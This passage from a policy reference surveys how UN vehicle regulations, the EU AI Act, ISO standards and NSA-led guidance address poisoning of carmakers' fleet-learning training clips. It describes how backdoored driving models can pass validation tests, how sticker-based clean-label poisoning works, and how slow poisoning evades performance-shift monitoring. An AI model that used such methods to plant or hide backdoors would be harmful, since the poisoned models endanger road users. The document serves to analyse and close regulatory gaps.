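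The measures leave many decisions to the carmaker. For example, the annex doesn't require cameras to authenticate their frames with MACs, and it mentions comparing data from different sources only as a possible defense against manipulated sensors.

The bigger gap for fleet learning is that the annex requires a vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives, but sets no matching duty for a server that receives clips from vehicles. The annex does list the case of a car giving the manufacturer's servers a false identity. The measure against this is access control, which an owner who can modify the car's hardware may be able to defeat.

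One entry comes close to data poisoning. It describes software that someone manipulates before an update, while the update process works correctly. A poisoned driving model would fit that description, but the listed measure, a secure update procedure, would still deliver the poisoned model to every car. An authority could nevertheless require a carmaker to address poisoning, because the risk assessment must cover any other relevant risk and the vehicle's interactions with outside systems.

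GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a UN working paper that treats a retrained model in a regulated safety system as a new version. The manufacturer has to validate and assess it again, then release it as a controlled update under UN Regulation 156. These checks happen before the retrained model reaches the road, but they apply to the finished model and may miss a backdoor designed to pass ordinary tests.

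### Recorders for crashes and automated driving

An event data recorder saves a short record of how a car moved around the time of a crash. UN Regulation 160 (reproduced on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) sets requirements for these recorders in cars and vans. The requirements leave out the vehicle identification number, location, date and time, and driver information. A training team would want nearly all of these to establish where a clip came from. Leaving them out protects privacy and does little harm to a crash investigation, because whoever reads the recorder usually has the car.

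In the United States, a federal rule called Part 563 specifies what event data recorders in light vehicles must save, but it doesn't require carmakers to install them. The rule covers crash data, not clips that carmakers collect for training.

Automated vehicles also need a record of whether a person or the software was driving, and on 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules that require one. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that every vehicle with an automated driving system must have a data storage system whose safety-relevant records are available for oversight. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the secretary of the working party behind them told the news agency AFP that they would take effect in January 2027.

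The forum adopted two versions. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis from May, the first binds the countries that apply it, while the second is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. A country that decides it can't adopt the template only has to explain why. As of May, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had asked for views on the draft template in January in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

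GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* indicates what the new recorders will hold. They log when somebody switches the automated system on or off, when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when it falls back to a safer state. They also store data on the vehicle's motion and its sensors around a collision or similar trigger. GlobalAutoRegs lists an amendment, proposed during the final negotiations, that would make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

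At 50 km/h, a car covers about 97 metres in seven seconds. If it ran a stop sign with stickers on it and hit someone at the junction, the recorded images would probably show the sign, and engineers could use them to start tracing the failure back to its training clips. But if the car hit nothing, the recorder might never trigger.

These recorders get the kind of protection that training logs lack. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, technical advice prepared as part of Britain's work on the UN rules, Chen and Hynd (2025) expect the recorders to meet standards for retention, access and tamper prevention. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must be retrievable through a publicly documented interface even if the carmaker stores it outside the vehicle. A carmaker might also train on these records, which would make a few of its clips better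 protected than the rest. However, the UN working party agreed that the recorders exist mainly to monitor safety and to show when the automated system was in control, according to minutes cited by GlobalAutoRegs.

China has moved further towards binding rules. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) reports that a safety standard for cars that can drive themselves under certain conditions becomes compulsory on 1 July 2027. A separate standard for driver-assistance systems includes data recording and applies from 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

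*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists many more. Its compiler used language models and tells readers to check the official texts, so some details may be wrong. According to the list, China already has a mandatory standard for automated-driving recorders, and in September 2026 its Supreme People's Court said that courts may order manufacturers to hand over true and complete records after a crash.

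The same list includes drafts more directly related to training. In November 2026 a Chinese standards committee published proposals for guidance on data security in automotive AI and on developing end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. A proposed mandatory standard on vehicle data security is open for comment until 19 December. It is too early to tell whether any of these will require carmakers to trace their training clips to the source.

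### The AI Act and industry standards

The EU's AI Act imposes the kind of duty that the vehicle rules lack. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires developers to manage how they collect training data and where it comes from. Article 12 requires automatic logs of a system's operation, and Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

These articles mostly do not apply to carmakers. The Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves vehicles under the EU's separate approval rules and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle approval rules. Whether the Commission copies the three articles into vehicle law therefore matters more to a carmaker than when they take effect.

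Carmakers also work to industry standards. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes a close match between Regulation 155 and ISO 21434, the main standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The newer ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and includes guidance on how developers specify, collect and maintain datasets. It mostly addresses errors and gaps in the data, not sabotage. A carmaker could follow both ISO documents and still have nobody responsible for dealing with owners who send in misleading clips.

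### Advice from the security agencies

The most detailed official advice on protecting training data is voluntary. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends many of the defences in this reference. It advises organisations to sign their original data, and anyone who changes that data to sign the new version. It also recommends recording what happens to the data in a signed ledger that allows additions but no changes. Any cropped or resized version that is kept should get a new entry.

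The agencies also recommend checking the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the team should abort the run and audit the whole database. A false alarm would be expensive for a carmaker with thousands of processors waiting, so it would make sense to run the check well before the scheduled start. The agencies were already recommending quantum-resistant signatures in May 2025, before the cryptographic weaknesses were announced in December 2026.

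Most advice on poisoning concerns data from the web. In one example, an attacker can spend as little as $60 to buy expired web addresses that a public dataset still points to. Fleet data is harder to reach, because an attacker needs a car, an insider or at least access to some roads that the fleet uses.

Some of the agencies' advice looks weak against a backdoor. They suggest that if there are only a few poisoned examples, adding clean data can outnumber them. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, training on far more clean data didn't prevent a backdoor. The agencies also suggest that sudden changes in a model's performance point to an attack, while gradual changes are more likely to reflect changes in the world. An attacker who sends two clips a week causes no sudden change, and a good backdoor doesn't affect ordinary performance.

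The paper recommends content credentials, the signed records that C2PA defines, but cautions that this metadata alone can't show whether content is true.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning includes a related problem, clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the examples but does not control their labels. Putting stickers on road signs for other people's cars to film is a physical version of this, since honest drivers supply the actions and the carmaker supplies the labels.

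### What is on sale and what is in use

Carmakers can already buy image sensors that authenticate their output, but this doesn't show that any of them use the feature.

There is stronger evidence that Tesla authenticates its cars, because the Berlin researchers extracted the key that a car's computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. This authentication protects the connection, but the researchers' work doesn't show whether Tesla also signs individual clips or keeps a signature after a clip arrives. Tesla's promise not to link fleet-learning clips to vehicles makes a permanent signed link unlikely, although a server could check the car's identity when a clip arrives and then delete it.

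NVIDIA's signing of the models in its catalogue is a real deployment, but it covers finished models and not the recordings they learned from.

None of this shows whether any fleet operator checks signatures on its training clips. An operator may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. Regulation 155 lets manufacturers submit sensitive information to the approval authority in confidence, so the authority may know more about a carmaker's practice than the public does.

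Companies that buy recordings from the public have a different problem, because people can fake data to get paid. Hivemapper, for instance, pays drivers in a crypto token for dashcam images of roads. Someone who only wants the money will choose the easiest fake that passes, such as old footage with a false location, which could unintentionally damage a driving model. Payment also leaves a trail, as in the bear-suit case, and the buyer can withhold it until other contributors have recorded the same street.

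Regulation 155 governs the approval of vehicle types, so it doesn't cover a dashcam that a driver sticks to the windscreen. The NSA's advice for outside data is more relevant. A buyer should check a dataset and sign it on arrival, and should consider requiring the supplier to certify that it contains no data known to be compromised. For web data, the agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. A buyer of road footage could similarly wait until several contributors have recorded a sign before trusting it, but one person with five dashcams could pose as several contributors.

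### Why crash records get more protection

A car's front camera may supply both the images in a crash record and a clip for training. Under the new UN rules, the carmaker has to protect the crash record and make it available to investigators. Regulation 155 protects the training clip only as it protects any other vehicle data, and it doesn't require the carmaker to know which car sent the clip.

A reasonable explanation for this is that a carmaker may have something to hide after a crash but already wants its training data to be accurate. But if a car running a poisoned model drives through a stop sign, it can hurt people at the junction who had no say in how much the carmaker spent on checking that data.

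A modest rule could narrow the gap by extending the duty that vehicles already have to servers. Before training on a clip, the carmaker would have to verify that it came from an authorised vehicle and keep a signed receipt. The receipts would need very little storage compared with the video, and an intake service could issue them without revealing the driver's identity to the training team.

An opportunity to propose this may come soon. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that seven parties, including the EU, China and the United States, asked in November 2026 for a second phase of work on the UN rules, with the first draft amendments due by January 2028. A new UN task force on exchanging information about driving scenarios is due to meet for the first time on 17 December 2026. If manufacturers share scenarios, a staged scenario could reach several companies' models, and each company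 would have a stronger interest in where the others' data came from.

Supporters of such a rule would need evidence that it solves a real problem. In a proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, Japan argues that regulators should add requirements only when the existing ones have clearly identified problems. The poisoned driving models described in this reference have all come from researchers' experiments.
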